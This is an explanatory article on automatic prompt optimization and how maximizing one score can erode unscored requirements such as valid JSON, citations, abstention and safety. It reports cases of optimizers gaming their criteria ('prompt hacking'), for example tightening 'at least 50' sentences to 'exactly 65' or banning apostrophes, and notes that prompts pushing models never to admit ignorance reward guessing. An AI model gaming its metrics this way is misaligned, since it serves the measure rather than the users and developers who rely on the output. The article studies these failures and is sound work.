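# Optimizing prompts for a single metric, and what it does to helpfulness, schema validity, groundedness and safety

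## How automated prompt rewriting works

Automatic prompt optimization uses a program to rewrite a language model's instructions so that the model's outputs score higher on some measure. The technique arose because language models are sensitive to wording. Two prompts that mean the same thing to a person can produce noticeably different results, so developers spend a lot of time trying different phrasings. A prompt optimizer automates this work by proposing new phrasings, usually with a second language model, and choosing among them by score.

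Automated prompt rewriting typically edits a system prompt, the instructions that a developer places before the user's messages and that stay the same across conversations. Many of the best models run behind an interface that hides their weights (the numbers a model learns in training). Developers who cannot retrain a model have to state most of what they want in the prompt, and they usually want several things at once.

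Take a software company that runs a support assistant. For each customer question, a search step fetches a few passages from the company's help documents, and the model receives those passages along with the question. A first version of the system prompt might read:

> Answer the customer's question using only the documents supplied. Reply with a JSON object containing "answer" (text), "sources" (a list of document IDs) and "refused" (true or false). Cite a document for every claim. If the request is unsafe, set "refused" to true and say why in one sentence.

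JSON is a text format for structured data. The company's website reads the fields from it, and if a bracket is missing, the customer sees an error message, however good the answer was. So this short prompt has to get the model to give useful answers, write valid JSON, stay faithful to the documents and refuse requests when appropriate. Rewording it to improve one of these can change how the model handles the others.

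### Four properties and their usual measures

Helpfulness is how well an output meets the user's needs. People or a language model with grading instructions (a "model judge") assess it, commonly by comparing two replies to the same question and choosing the better one. Where questions have known answers, developers often measure correctness instead. This is narrower, because a correct reply can still be useless to a customer who cannot follow it.

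An output is schema-valid if it parses and has exactly the required fields and types. For example, a reply fails if it sets "refused" to the word "no" when the schema requires true or false. Schema validity is the easiest of the four qualities to measure, because a short program can check every reply against the schema and calculate the percentage that pass.

An answer is grounded if the source text given to the model supports its claims. To measure this, evaluators usually split each answer into single claims, have a judge check whether the source passages support each one, and report the share that are supported. Groundedness differs from truth, because an accurate statement about a refund policy is still ungrounded if none of the passages contains it. It also differs from correct citation, because an answer may rest entirely on one document and cite another.

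For the support assistant, safety means avoiding harmful content and private data in its output and refusing the requests it should refuse. Evaluators typically send it a fixed set of harmful requests and measure the share it refuses. An assistant that refused everything would score perfectly on this test, so a careful evaluation also counts over-refusals, which are refusals of harmless requests.

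### The optimization loop

Suppose now that the company has a few hundred past questions with approved answers, and hands them to a prompt optimizer. Most optimizers run some version of this loop:

1. The task model, which is the model that serves customers, answers a batch of questions under the current prompt. In the first round that is the seed prompt quoted above.
2. A scoring function gives each output a number, for instance 1 if it agrees with the approved answer and 0 if it does not. The average of these numbers is the target metric.
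3. A language model reads the current prompt together with some evidence of how it performed, and writes a new version, the candidate.
4. The task model answers questions under the candidate, and the scoring function grades those answers too.
5. If the candidate scores better, the optimizer keeps it as a basis for further rewriting. Otherwise it discards it. The loop then starts again, until the budget runs out.

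In symbols, the optimizer is looking for

$$p^{*}=\arg\max_{p}\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f\big(M(p\oplus x_i),\,y_i\big)$$

where $p$ is a prompt, $x_i$ is one of $n$ example inputs, $p\oplus x_i$ is the prompt joined to that input, $M$ is the task model, $y_i$ is the reference information for grading (here the approved answer) and $f$ is the scoring function. Ramnath, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Survey of Automatic Prompt Optimization Techniques*, give the objective in essentially this form. They add that nobody can solve it exactly, because the number of possible word sequences is astronomically large, so every practical method is a search that settles for an approximate answer. They also describe task accuracy as the most widespread choice of $f$.

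For the support assistant, a seed prompt that gets 41 of 50 questions right scores 0.82. A candidate that gets 43 right scores 0.86 and wins. Whether the candidate's replies still parse doesn't affect the comparison unless $f$ checks for it.

The formula places no restriction on $f$. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025) ran their optimizer, GEPA, with the sign of the score reversed, so that it searched for prompts that made a model worse at competition mathematics. The prompts still had to describe the task correctly. The winning prompt included remarks about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins. With it, GPT-5 Mini's accuracy on 30 problems, each attempted five times, fell from 76% to 10%. Most of the responses ended with the literal placeholder text from the format instruction instead of an answer, so the optimizer had broken the output format with sentences that had nothing to do with format.

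### Training, validation and test examples

Standard practice is to divide the examples used in prompt optimization into three separate sets. The optimizer writes candidate prompts using the training set and chooses among them using the validation set. The test set is used once, at the end, to measure the chosen prompt. In experiments by Agrawal and colleagues, optimizers could read the training examples in full, but for the validation examples they could see only the scores of their prompts.

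An example from the documentation for MLflow, an open-source toolkit for building and evaluating machine-learning systems, illustrates the reason for the separation. *Optimize Prompts* starts from a one-line instruction to sort sentences from medical abstracts into five sections. The training set has twenty labelled sentences, including one that says the results of a study "will provide information" about online programs and is labelled "conclusions". The optimized prompt, several hundred words long, includes a rule that sentences beginning this way are conclusions. The rule may be sound in general, or it may be overfitted to the training sentence, and a score on that sentence can't show which.

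Tools do not always enforce the separation. GEPA reuses the training set for validation if the user supplies no validation set, according to *optimize*, the reference page for the software's main function. Researchers tend to be stricter. *MAS-PromptBench* (2026), a benchmark of prompt optimization for systems of several cooperating models, keeps the seed prompts unless the optimized ones beat them on validation data. Its final evaluation excludes every example the optimizer used.

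### What the optimizer sees when it rewrites

The well-known optimizers differ mainly in step 3, in the evidence that the rewriting model receives, and in step 5, in what they keep.

*Large Language Models as Optimizers* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced OPRO, which uses the sparsest evidence. The rewriting model reads a "meta-prompt" that lists earlier prompts with their training accuracies, sorted from worst to best, along with a few sample problems. It then writes several new prompts intended to score higher, up to eight per step in the main experiments. The model isn't told what went wrong with earlier prompts, so it has to infer from the list what the better ones have in common. On GSM8K, a collection of school-level word problems, Google's PaLM 2-L model got 34.0% right with no instruction and 71.8% with "Let's think step by step". The best prompt OPRO found, "Take a deep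 breath and work on this problem step-by-step", raised accuracy to 80.2%, and another, "Break this down", reached 79.9%. These differences seem hard to predict from the wording.

ProTeGi and TextGrad give the rewriting model a written critique. Both are presented as textual counterparts of gradient descent, which trains neural networks by repeatedly adjusting their weights in the direction that reduces the error. *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization* (Melcer, Chen and colleagues, 2025) breaks the method into three requests to a language model. The model first describes how a given answer should change to get a better evaluation, then how the system prompt should change to produce that improvement, and finally writes a new prompt that applies the advice. ProTeGi collects several critiques per round, writes several candidates from each, and keeps a small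 group of the best for the next round, whereas TextGrad works only from the current top-scoring prompt.

Melcer and colleagues doubt that the critiques work like gradients. They deliberately gave the optimizer wrong reference answers, which should have made the prompts worse if the critiques did work that way, but found no significant drop in the resulting prompts' accuracy on three sets of reasoning problems. This null result is reasonably informative for the simple version of the method, which had 30 trials per configuration, but not for the version that checks candidates on validation data, which had only five. The explanation they favor is that rewriting mostly improves the general format of answers and adds broad advice, such as reasoning before answering or never concluding "unknown", and rarely draws on any particular question. If that holds more widely, a rewrite aimed at accuracy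 would mostly change how the support assistant lays out and phrases its replies, which the format and citation rules also govern.

MIPROv2 collects possible instructions and worked examples, then searches for a good combination to include in the prompt. Testing every combination is impractical, so it fits a statistical model to the scores so far and uses the model's predictions to choose which combination to test next. The worked examples make its prompts long. Agrawal and colleagues found that GEPA's prompts were up to 9.2 times shorter than MIPROv2's.

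GEPA (Genetic-Pareto) gives the rewriting model the fullest evidence. In each round, it picks a prompt from its pool and runs it on a small batch of training examples, three by default in the current software. It records the whole execution trace, including the model's reasoning, any tool calls, such as searches, and the final output. A feedback function returns a score and, where possible, a comment on what went wrong, such as the error message from a program that failed to compile. The rewriting model reads the prompt, traces, scores and comments, identifies which instructions caused the failures, and writes a revision. GEPA runs the revision on the same batch. If the score improves, GEPA evaluates the revision on the full validation set and adds it to the pool; otherwise, it discards it. When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the prompt with the highest average score on the validation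 set.

The rewrites can be drastic. In a system that searches twice before answering a question, the seed prompt for the second search was one line naming the input and output fields. GEPA turned it into a page of advice on finding what the first search had missed, including a sample query about the population of the Madeira archipelago.

If the feedback function's comment on a support reply mentions that the JSON did not parse, the rewriting model can tighten the format instruction. But whether the revision is kept depends only on the numeric score. GEPA's documentation page *Acceptance Criterion* states that, by default, the sum of the scores on the small batch must strictly increase. A user can replace that rule with one that uses several scores.

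Agrawal and colleagues ran their own comparison on six benchmarks, with GPT-4.1 Mini as the task model. They report average scores of 53.0 for the unoptimized prompts, 58.7 for MIPROv2, 59.1 for TextGrad and 65.2 for GEPA. The number of scored attempts per run varies widely. With a smaller task model, Qwen3 8B, their runs took about 1,800 to 7,100 attempts per benchmark, most of them for validation. *MEMO* (2026), a study of language models that play multi-turn games, capped each GEPA run at 100.

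### Best on different examples, or on different criteria

The original GEPA algorithm compares prompts example by example on a single metric. The "Pareto" in its name can mislead readers, because a Pareto set in economics and engineering usually concerns several criteria, such as cost and quality. Such a set contains the options that no other option matches on every criterion and beats on at least one. Readers might therefore expect GEPA to keep one prompt that is strong on accuracy and another that is strong on safety.

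In an invented example, the support assistant answers four validation questions with each of three prompts, and the scorer grades each answer for correctness from 0 to 1.

| Prompt | Billing | Password | Export | Refund | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.75 |
| Q | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.73 |
| R | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.68 |

GEPA first finds which prompts have the top score on each question. P leads on billing and export, Q leads on refunds, and P and R tie on passwords. GEPA then removes R, because P does at least as well on every question and better on three. It picks the next prompt to rewrite at random from the remaining two, weighting each by the number of questions on which it leads, so P has a three-in-four chance and Q one in four. GEPA keeps Q despite its lower average because Q evidently contains something about refunds that P lacks.

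*KISS Sorcar* (2026), a paper on a programming assistant, states the same idea for answers that are either right or wrong. A new prompt may not join the set if an existing prompt already gets all the same examples right. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026) reports a run on mathematics problems in which two proposals failed on the small batch and never reached full validation. Another proposal had a lower average than the leading prompt but did better on some problems, so GEPA kept it as a possible parent.

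The variety seems to help. Agrawal and colleagues changed only the selection rule and compared the results on four benchmarks with Qwen3 8B. Always rewriting the top scorer raised the average by 6.1 points over the unoptimized prompts, keeping the four best raised it by 5.1, and the example-by-example rule raised it by 12.4. For the support assistant, though, every cell in the table above is still a correctness score, so if P and Q both left out their citations half the time, the procedure would not detect it. *MAGE* (2026), by contrast, builds its Pareto set from separate criteria, including accuracy and prompt length.

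GEPA's software has since moved in that direction. *Candidate Selection Strategies* lists four ways to define the set: by validation example, by criterion, by both together, or by every pairing of an example with a criterion. The main optimization function still defaults to examples alone. A newer function, optimize_anything, can rewrite code and other text as well as prompts, and it defaults to examples and criteria together.

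Even the version by criterion leaves out some candidates that a full Pareto set would include. The documentation gives an example of three candidates with accuracy and speed scores of (0.95, 0.30), (0.50, 0.90) and (0.80, 0.70). Neither of the others beats the third on both measures, and many users would prefer it. But because it comes first on neither, GEPA never selects it for further rewriting unless the user installs a custom rule.

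### Naming one scorer or several

What $f$ measures is up to the user, who typically decides it in a line or two of code. DSPy, a programming library that includes GEPA, requires a single metric function. MLflow accepts a list of scorers, and its basic example names one:

```python
scorers=[Correctness(model="openai:/gpt-5-mini")]
```

Databricks' guide *MLflow Prompt Optimization (beta)* offers two ready-made recipes, one that optimizes for correctness and one for safety, each with a model judge as the only scorer. In the guide's sample result, the seed prompt "Answer this question" has grown into a set of guidelines that call for a single clear statement and forbid extra details or context. Those guidelines suit a geography quiz, but in the support assistant's prompt they would conflict with the instruction to cite a document for every claim.

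An MLflow user can track more than one property by listing several scorers and giving a formula to combine them. The documentation's example weights accuracy at 0.7 and brevity at 0.3. If the user gives no formula and all the scorers return numbers, MLflow adds the scores up. With a plain sum, a candidate prompt that gains 0.10 on correctness and loses 0.05 on schema validity has a higher total. The search optimizes this total, but the results include starting and final values for each scorer, so the user can spot the loss afterwards.

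## Why a gain on one score can cost what is not scored

A rewrite that raises the support assistant's accuracy score can also break its JSON or drop its citations, in three ways. The optimizer may remove an instruction because the score doesn't depend on it. Accuracy and the other property may compete for something limited, such as space in the reply. Or the rewrite may raise the score without improving what the developer wanted it to measure. These problems need different remedies. If the developer locks the citation rule, the optimizer can't remove it, but the assistant may still omit citations to meet a new demand for brevity.

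### Instructions the score does not protect

People who maintain prompts by hand add small fixes over time. Suppose the support team found that the assistant was greeting customers before the JSON, which broke the website, and added the line "Write nothing before the opening brace". Suppose also that a model judge scores correctness, and a greeting before the JSON doesn't affect the score. A candidate prompt without the line then scores the same as one with it, and an optimizer that writes a whole new prompt each round has many chances to drop it.

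People who build and test optimizers take precautions against losing format rules. In *PrefPO*, Singhal, Tambwekar and Maamari (2026) describe an optimizer that has a model compare the outputs of two prompts and then rewrites the prompt with the worse outputs. For their tests on reasoning problems, they added a warning to the rewriting request to keep the rules on how to output an answer, because the evaluation needs them. Melcer and colleagues kept their formatting instructions outside the text that the optimizer could change. These precautions don't show how often rules disappear without them. But accuracy figures from such experiments were obtained with safeguards for the format rules, and a developer who gives a tool a whole system prompt may not have those safeguards.

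Sometimes a score protects a requirement it doesn't measure directly. Singhal and colleagues tested models on a task that asks how many objects a question lists. GPT-5 scored 9.2% with an unoptimized prompt, while the older GPT-4o scored 74.8%. They attribute GPT-5's low accuracy to the formatting of its outputs, so to raise accuracy there, an optimizer would have to fix the format first. On the same set of tasks, they graded TextGrad's answers with a model judge so that formatting would not count against it. That is a fair way to compare reasoning, but the resulting score no longer protects the format.

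### Competition for the same words

A customer will read only so much, and most systems cap the number of tokens (word fragments) in a reply. Citing a document for every claim uses some of that space. Melcer and colleagues mention that the general advice optimizers tend to add includes instructions to answer concisely to avoid hitting a length limit. In the support assistant, such an instruction could raise accuracy by preventing cut-off answers, but it could also cause the assistant to leave out citations. Advice never to conclude "unknown" similarly reduces honesty, because a score that gives no credit for admitting ignorance rewards guessing.

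Economists have a theory of how this problem arises with employees. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, begin with a dispute over paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Critics expected teachers to drill the tested basics and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and communication skills. Factory workers paid per piece may produce more at lower quality. If inspectors enforce quality, the workers may neglect the shared machines instead.

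In the formal model, a worker divides effort between a task that the employer can measure and one that the employer cannot. When the worker does some of both, the best bonus rate for the measured task is

$$\alpha_1=\frac{B_1-B_2\,C_{12}/C_{22}}{1+r\sigma_1^2\,(C_{11}-C_{12}^2/C_{22})}$$

where $B_1$ and $B_2$ are the values to the employer of a little more effort on the measured and unmeasured tasks. $C$ is the worker's private cost of effort. $C_{11}$ and $C_{22}$ describe how quickly each task gets harder as the worker does more of it, and $C_{12}$ describes how much harder one task becomes when the worker does more of the other. The denominator accounts for noise in the measurement, $\sigma_1^2$, and the worker's dislike of risk, $r$.

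If a worker does not mind risk and two tasks are each worth 1 at the margin, the employer should set the bonus for the measured task at $1-C_{12}/C_{22}$. When the ratio $C_{12}/C_{22}$ is 0.5, effort on the measured task makes the other task harder, and the bonus should be 0.5. At a ratio of 1, it should be zero. When the ratio is −0.5, the tasks help each other, and the bonus should rise to 1.5. So rewarding the measured task hurts the unmeasured one only when the two are substitutes.

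Holmstrom and Milgrom also examine a home renovation in which something nobody can measure, such as attention to detail, is essential to the job's value. They prove that the owner should pay a fixed wage with no bonus for finishing on time, even if the contractor is indifferent to risk. The proof assumes the contractor will do some work without a bonus and divide it among tasks as the owner asks. A task model under a hand-written prompt is somewhat like that contractor, because it already tries to follow every instruction. If the analogy holds, a company could sometimes do better by leaving its prompt alone than by optimizing it for one score.

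Much of the economic model does not fit prompts, because an optimizer earns no wage and has no aversion to effort or risk. The model is still useful for its distinction between properties that improve together and properties that trade off, which developers have to test for each pair. Brevity and citation are plausible substitutes, so improving one would tend to worsen the other. Correctness and valid JSON help each other if the scorer can read only replies that parse, as the GPT-5 counting result suggests, but they may have little to do with each other if the scorer also accepts malformed JSON.

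### How selection turns a correlation into a loss

Simple statistics can give a sense of the size of the effect. Imagine that an optimizer has written a pool of candidates that differ in their target score and in one unscored property, say the percentage of claims with a citation. Assume that both vary across candidates in a bell-shaped (normal) distribution. A candidate's unscored property is then

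$$U=\mu+\rho\,\sigma Z+\sigma\sqrt{1-\rho^2}\;\varepsilon$$

where $\mu$ is the pool's average on that property and $\sigma$ its standard deviation, $\rho$ is its correlation with the target score, $Z$ is how many standard deviations the candidate's target score lies above average, and $\varepsilon$ is random variation unrelated to the target. Choosing the top scorer means choosing the highest $Z$. This choice doesn't favor any particular value of $\varepsilon$, which therefore averages zero for the winner. The expected change from the pool's average is

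$$\mathbb{E}[U_{\text{best}}]-\mu=\rho\,\sigma\,m_N$$

where $m_N$ is the expected maximum of $N$ independent draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 1.16 for 5 draws, 1.87 for 20 and 2.51 for 100.

For a standard deviation of 5 points, the formula gives these average changes in the unscored property:

| Candidates | Correlation −0.4 | Correlation 0 | Correlation +0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
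| 5 | −2.3 points | 0 | +2.3 points |
| 20 | −3.7 points | 0 | +3.7 points |
| 100 | −5.0 points | 0 | +5.0 points |

If the target score and an unscored measure have a correlation of −0.4, choosing the best of 20 candidates lowers the unscored measure by 0.4 × 5 × 1.87 = 3.7 points on average. With no correlation the selection is harmless, and with a positive one it helps. Twenty times as many candidates only about double the loss. If the target score also has a standard deviation of 5 points, the winner of 20 gains 9.3 points on the target, so each point gained lowers the unscored measure by 0.4 of a point, regardless of the number of candidates. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much a missing citation costs the company.

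These are averages over many searches. In a single search with 20 candidates and a correlation of −0.4, the winner still has about a one-in-five chance of beating the pool's average on the unscored property. A developer who runs the optimizer once and sees no harm has learned little about the correlation.

The comparison is with the average of the candidate pool, and the seed prompt may score quite differently. Suppose the hand-tuned seed produces citations for 99% of claims, but rewriting tends to weaken the citation rule, so the candidates average 95%. The company then loses 4 points even if the correlation between the optimized score and the citation rate is zero. With a correlation of −0.4, the expected citation rate for the best of 20 candidates is 91.3%, a loss of 7.7 points from the seed. Deleted instructions lower the citation rate across the pool, and competition between the two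 goals lowers the top scorer's rate further. The selected prompt could also cite more claims than the seed, if the seed was a careless one-liner that almost any rewrite improves.

The correlation of −0.4 is an assumption, and the model is simplified in other ways. A bell curve fits badly when most candidates score near 100%, because percentages cannot go higher. The scores used for selection are also partly luck, which weakens their correlation with everything else. Finally, the candidates are not independent, because optimizers such as GEPA rewrite earlier winners, so a loss in one round can carry over into the next and accumulate.

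### What happens if the search continues

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, studied the limiting case of optimizing an incomplete objective. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each, but the machine's objective includes only some of them. A shared constraint limits the attributes, so at some point more of one means less of another. The machine keeps optimizing until its objective is as high as the constraint allows.

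If this process converges to a fixed point, every attribute missing from the objective ends up at its lowest possible value, because otherwise the machine could reduce that attribute slightly and gain on the objective. A second theorem shows that optimization eventually takes the person's total welfare below any given level if the lowest possible value of a missing attribute is low enough for that level. This theorem requires, roughly, that no attribute can go to infinity while total welfare stays above a fixed level.

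Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a content recommendation system whose designer cares about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Total welfare is the sum of these four values, and the sum of their squares can be at most 100. The system's objective includes only revenue and engagement. Suppose revenue and engagement each start at 1, and diversity and well-being each start at 7, for a total of 16. If the system raises revenue and engagement equally, the total first climbs to 20, when all four values equal 5. It then falls to about 14.1, when diversity and well-being reach zero and the other two reach 7.07. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell plot the same pattern of an early gain, a plateau and a decline.

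Prompt optimization mostly happens early on that curve, if the curve applies at all. Searches stop far short of the best possible prompt, and many seed prompts are rough enough that a rewrite can improve several properties at once, so the shared constraint does not yet bind. The constraint is realistic for reply length but less so for valid JSON, since a closing bracket takes up almost no room. The percentage of valid replies also cannot fall below zero, although zero would be the worst possible result for the support assistant's website. The theorem is therefore a reason to take more care with long searches and well-tuned seeds, but it does not predict that an ordinary run will do damage.

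The NeurIPS meta-review of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020) was favorable overall but included a concern about how far the results apply to current real-world settings. The paper's theory offers two remedies, either limiting how much the machine may change or letting the person revise the objective as the attributes shift.

### Goodhart's law

In the cases so far, the target score has accurately measured one property, but it can stop doing so once an optimizer selects for it. This is Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people use them for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms behind it, using $M$ for the measure and $G$ for the goal.

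The mildest form, called regressional, requires only an imperfect measure, $M=G+\text{noise}$, where $M$ is the measure and $G$ is the goal. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. Tall players are better on average, but the tallest candidate is probably not the best player, because ability also depends on other things. Selecting on the measure still improves the goal, but by less than the measure suggests. Likewise, a prompt with a very high correctness score is probably good, but part of its score is probably luck.

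In the extremal case, the measure and the goal agree over the ordinary range but diverge beyond it. Manheim and Garrabrant mention an instrument that underreports wind speed once the wind exceeds its design limits. A brevity score for support replies could fail the same way. Cutting a rambling reply from 300 words to 100 probably helps the customer, but cutting it to 10 removes the steps they needed. *Embedded Agency* describes this kind of failure as harder to anticipate than the regressional kind because the change in behavior is sharp.

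One form of the causal mechanism is changing the measure directly without affecting the goal, as when a teacher alters students' grades. A prompt could do the same by telling the task model to write in a confident tone, if the model judge gives confident answers higher marks. The adversarial mechanism involves another party with its own goals. For example, Holmstrom and Milgrom report that in 1989 a ninth-grade teacher in South Carolina was caught giving her students answers to a statewide test to improve her performance rating. Ordinary prompt optimizers have no separate goal, so the adversarial analysis applies to them only loosely, but they can still raise the measure in ways the developer didn't foresee.

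In the basic model behind the regressional and extremal cases, selection keeps the states above a cutoff from a fixed set of possible states. Prompt optimization is often closer to evolutionary selection, which Manheim and Garrabrant mention but leave out of their basic model. The categories are therefore more useful for diagnosing a failure than for predicting its size.

In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak version of the law, in which too much optimization is merely useless, from a strong version, in which it is harmful. In their analysis, which version applies depends on how the gap between measure and goal is distributed. Long tails, where extreme discrepancies are relatively common, favor the strong version. Their results describe what happens as the measure goes to its limit, so they do not transfer directly to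 a short search over scores between 0 and 1. In such a search, the practical counterpart of a long tail is an occasional candidate that scores well but is badly wrong in some other respect, and a larger pool of candidates is more likely to contain one.

### Prompts that game their criteria

Singhal and colleagues looked for gaming in optimized prompts and called it "prompt hacking", though no outside attacker is involved. They started with IFEval, a benchmark of 541 prompts with requirements a program can check, such as a minimum number of sentences or a forbidden letter. They kept the 148 prompts on which GPT-4o failed at least once in 20 attempts. They then optimized each prompt separately over 15 rounds with TextGrad and with their own optimizer, PrefPO, using GPT-5 to write the revisions and GPT-4o as the task model.

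By the main measure, a prompt succeeded only if all 20 responses to it met every criterion. TextGrad's success rate was 84.5% and PrefPO's was 82.4%, a difference well within the margin of error. GPT-4.1, used as a judge, then checked the rewritten prompts for restrictions tighter than the criteria required. It flagged 85.8% of TextGrad's prompts and 37.2% of PrefPO's in at least two of three votes.

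The paper illustrates the behavior with two TextGrad rewrites. In one, a requirement for "at least 50" sentences became "exactly 65". In the other, the new prompt banned words that the original task allowed. Both changes make a pass more likely by leaving a safety margin. The responses still meet the original criteria, but the first rewrite rules out a 52-sentence response even when that would serve the user better.

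In another example, the task was to write a poem about two people meeting in a coffee shop, with a fixed question as its last line. TextGrad's prompt grew to 4,002 characters. To protect the last line, it banned quotation marks and apostrophes throughout the poem, which ruled out contractions and possessives. It also banned accented letters, so "café" had to become "cafe". PrefPO's prompt for the same poem had 350 characters, and both prompts passed every time.

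Singhal and colleagues say that such restrictions degrade responses in ways the target metric does not measure. That seems likely for a poem without apostrophes. But they measured pass rates and the text of the prompts, not the quality of the responses, so the harm is still an inference.

Across the 148 items, TextGrad's prompts averaged 14.7 times the length of the originals, and PrefPO's averaged 4.7 times. The share of repeated three-word sequences rose by about 12 percentage points with TextGrad and 4 with PrefPO. In the separate tests on reasoning problems, repetition reached 34% in MIPROv2's prompts, compared with 1.4% in PrefPO's. Some of MIPROv2's repetition probably comes from its worked examples, which share a format. Long, repetitive prompts make it harder for a person to check whether an old rule has survived, or to find which of several versions of a rule caused an error.

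The gaming percentages need some caution. The judge also flagged 12.8% of the original prompts, which no optimizer had touched. One of them asked for startup ideas for developing regions and added that the response should be in English, which none of its criteria required. Singhal and colleagues therefore put more weight on the difference between the optimizers than on the absolute rates. Prompt length may explain part of that difference, because the judge was instructed to check every line for extra restrictions and TextGrad's prompts were about three times as long as PrefPO's. The judge's three votes were usually unanimous, but it could have made the same mistake each time.

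The comparison also comes from the developers of one of the two optimizers, and their human check was preliminary. Sixteen researchers and engineers at their company, Distyl AI, rated prompts for 10 of the items on readability, quality of specification and ease of maintenance. They rated PrefPO's prompts higher, at 3.53 versus 2.60 out of 6, without knowing which optimizer had written each prompt. Agreement among the raters was low, at 0.17 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They were not asked about gaming, so the finding about gaming is based only on the model judge's ratings.

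The same study includes a small test of limiting how much an optimizer changes a prompt. In a variant called PrefPO-Minimal, the rewriting request included an instruction to make minimal changes. The resulting prompts averaged 2.2 times the original length, and the judge flagged 31% of them. The variant's success rate was 75.7%, nearly 7 points below the standard version's, although the margins of error overlap.

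## How better answers can come with output that does not parse

To find out whether optimization makes replies worse, researchers have to run the old and new prompts on the same questions and check every reply against the requirements that the score does not measure. In *Do Prompt Optimizers Break Requirements They Are Not Scored On?*, Han and Kim (2026) did this for GEPA, MIPROv2 and TextGrad. They preregistered their hypotheses, measures and statistical tests by fixing them in a tagged version of their code before the main runs, but did not use an outside registry.

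By those definitions, all three optimizers made outputs worse on requirements that the score left out. Han and Kim found that nearly all of the failures came from replies that hit the length limit before reaching the answer.

### Four requirements and one score

The study used three public tasks. HotpotQA contains questions that require facts from more than one paragraph, and supplies the right paragraphs mixed with irrelevant ones. Each SQuAD 2.0 question is about a single passage, which sometimes does not contain the answer. The third task was IFEval, the benchmark of instructions that a program can check.

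For the two question-answering tasks, the seed prompt resembled the support assistant's. It described the task briefly and then stated each requirement in a sentence:

- **Format:** reply with a single JSON object and nothing else, using exactly the keys shown.
- **Citation (HotpotQA only):** list the titles of the supporting paragraphs, using only titles that appear in the context.
- **Abstention:** answer "UNANSWERABLE" if the context does not contain enough information.
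- **Length:** keep the answer to at most 20 words.

A program checked all four without a model judge. The citation check confirms only that the cited titles exist in the input and that the answer to an answerable question cites at least one. It does not test whether the cited paragraph supports the answer.

The optimizers could rewrite the whole prompt, and the only score they received was exact match, the share of answerable questions on which the model gave the reference answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 was the task model, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrote the candidate prompts. Han and Kim ran each optimizer three times on each task, for a total of 27 runs, with at most 500 calls to the task model per run. The training and validation questions for HotpotQA and SQuAD 2.0 were all answerable, so abstaining was never correct during optimization on these two tasks. In the test sets, abstaining was correct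 for 150 of the 450 HotpotQA questions, whose supporting paragraphs had been removed, and for half of the 400 SQuAD 2.0 questions, which had no answer in the passage.

For each test question, Han and Kim compared the reply under the seed prompt with the reply under the optimized one. They counted a new violation when the seed prompt's reply met a requirement and the optimized prompt's reply broke it, and a repair when the reverse happened. Net regression is new violations minus repairs, divided by the number of questions. For example, if a rewrite breaks the citation rule on 60 of 450 questions and repairs it on 15, the net regression is 45/450, or 10 percentage points. Running the seed prompt twice produced new violations on at most 0.7% of questions for any requirement, so random variation between runs was small.

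### The first reading

On HotpotQA, exact match rose from 19.3% with the seed prompt to 53.6% with GEPA's prompts, 51.7% with TextGrad's and 40.6% with MIPROv2's. Some of these gains may come from the wording of answers, because a correct answer phrased differently from the reference doesn't count as an exact match.

The same prompts did badly on the unscored requirements. Net regression in citation validity was 10.7 points for TextGrad, 22.3 for GEPA and 41.6 for MIPROv2, the last being about 187 of the 450 questions in an average run. Abstention looked even worse. The seed prompt had produced the required "UNANSWERABLE" on 89.3% of the unanswerable questions, but MIPROv2's prompts produced it on only 22.2%. A developer reading these numbers would conclude that optimization had taught the model to invent sources and to guess.

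### Strict and lenient parsing

That conclusion depends on how the checking program reads a reply. Suppose the support assistant, asked about a refund, writes this:

```
The customer bought an annual plan 12 days ago. Document D14 allows
refunds within 30 days, so this purchase qualifies.

{"answer": "Yes, you can get a full refund.", "sources": ["D14"], "refused": false}
```

A strict parser treats the whole reply as JSON and fails at the first word. A lenient parser searches the reply for a JSON object, finds one in the last line and reads all three fields correctly. It would also handle a code fence, the pair of markers that chat models often put around code. If the reply had stopped after "so this purchase", neither parser would have found an answer.

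The choice of parser can change measured accuracy a great deal. In *Say What You Mean*, Kurt scored stored replies from the model Llama 3 8B on a puzzle called Last Letter, which asks for the last letters of four names joined together. A strict search pattern counted 35% of the replies as correct. Adding a few patterns that accepted variants such as "AAA R" for "AAAR" raised the figure for the same replies to 61%.

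Han and Kim used both kinds of parsing. Their format requirement is strict, so any text outside the JSON object violates it. For exact match and the other three requirements, they extracted the first JSON object in the reply. If they found none, the reply scored zero on exact match and was counted as violating each of those three requirements that applied to the question. They set this rule in advance, and it is reasonable for a product, since a customer who receives no answer also receives no citation. But under this rule, one missing object can count as a failure of citation, abstention and length at once.

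### Replies that ended before the answer

Han and Kim became suspicious because the three kinds of violation rose and fell together across runs, so they separated the stored replies that contained an extractable object from those that didn't. Under the seed prompt, 0.7% of HotpotQA replies had no extractable object. Under the optimized prompts, the share rose to 13.9% for TextGrad, 27.5% for GEPA and 47.0% for MIPROv2. Of the 1,110 new citation violations, 1,092 were replies with no extractable object.

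The new prompts led the model to reason before writing the JSON object, often by restating the question and working through the paragraphs. The experiment capped replies to these questions at 200 tokens, and all 1,629 unparseable replies in the two question-answering tasks were exactly 200 tokens long. Han and Kim did not store the reason each reply ended, but the cap almost certainly cut these replies off.

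On questions where both prompts produced an extractable object, citation validity was 1.8 to 2.7 points higher after optimization, and abstention and answer length worsened by no more than 1 point. However, these may have been the easier questions, since the model finished its reasoning on them within 200 tokens. Han and Kim therefore reran the same prompts with a cap of 1,024 tokens and changed nothing else. All 4,500 replies ended normally and contained a readable object.

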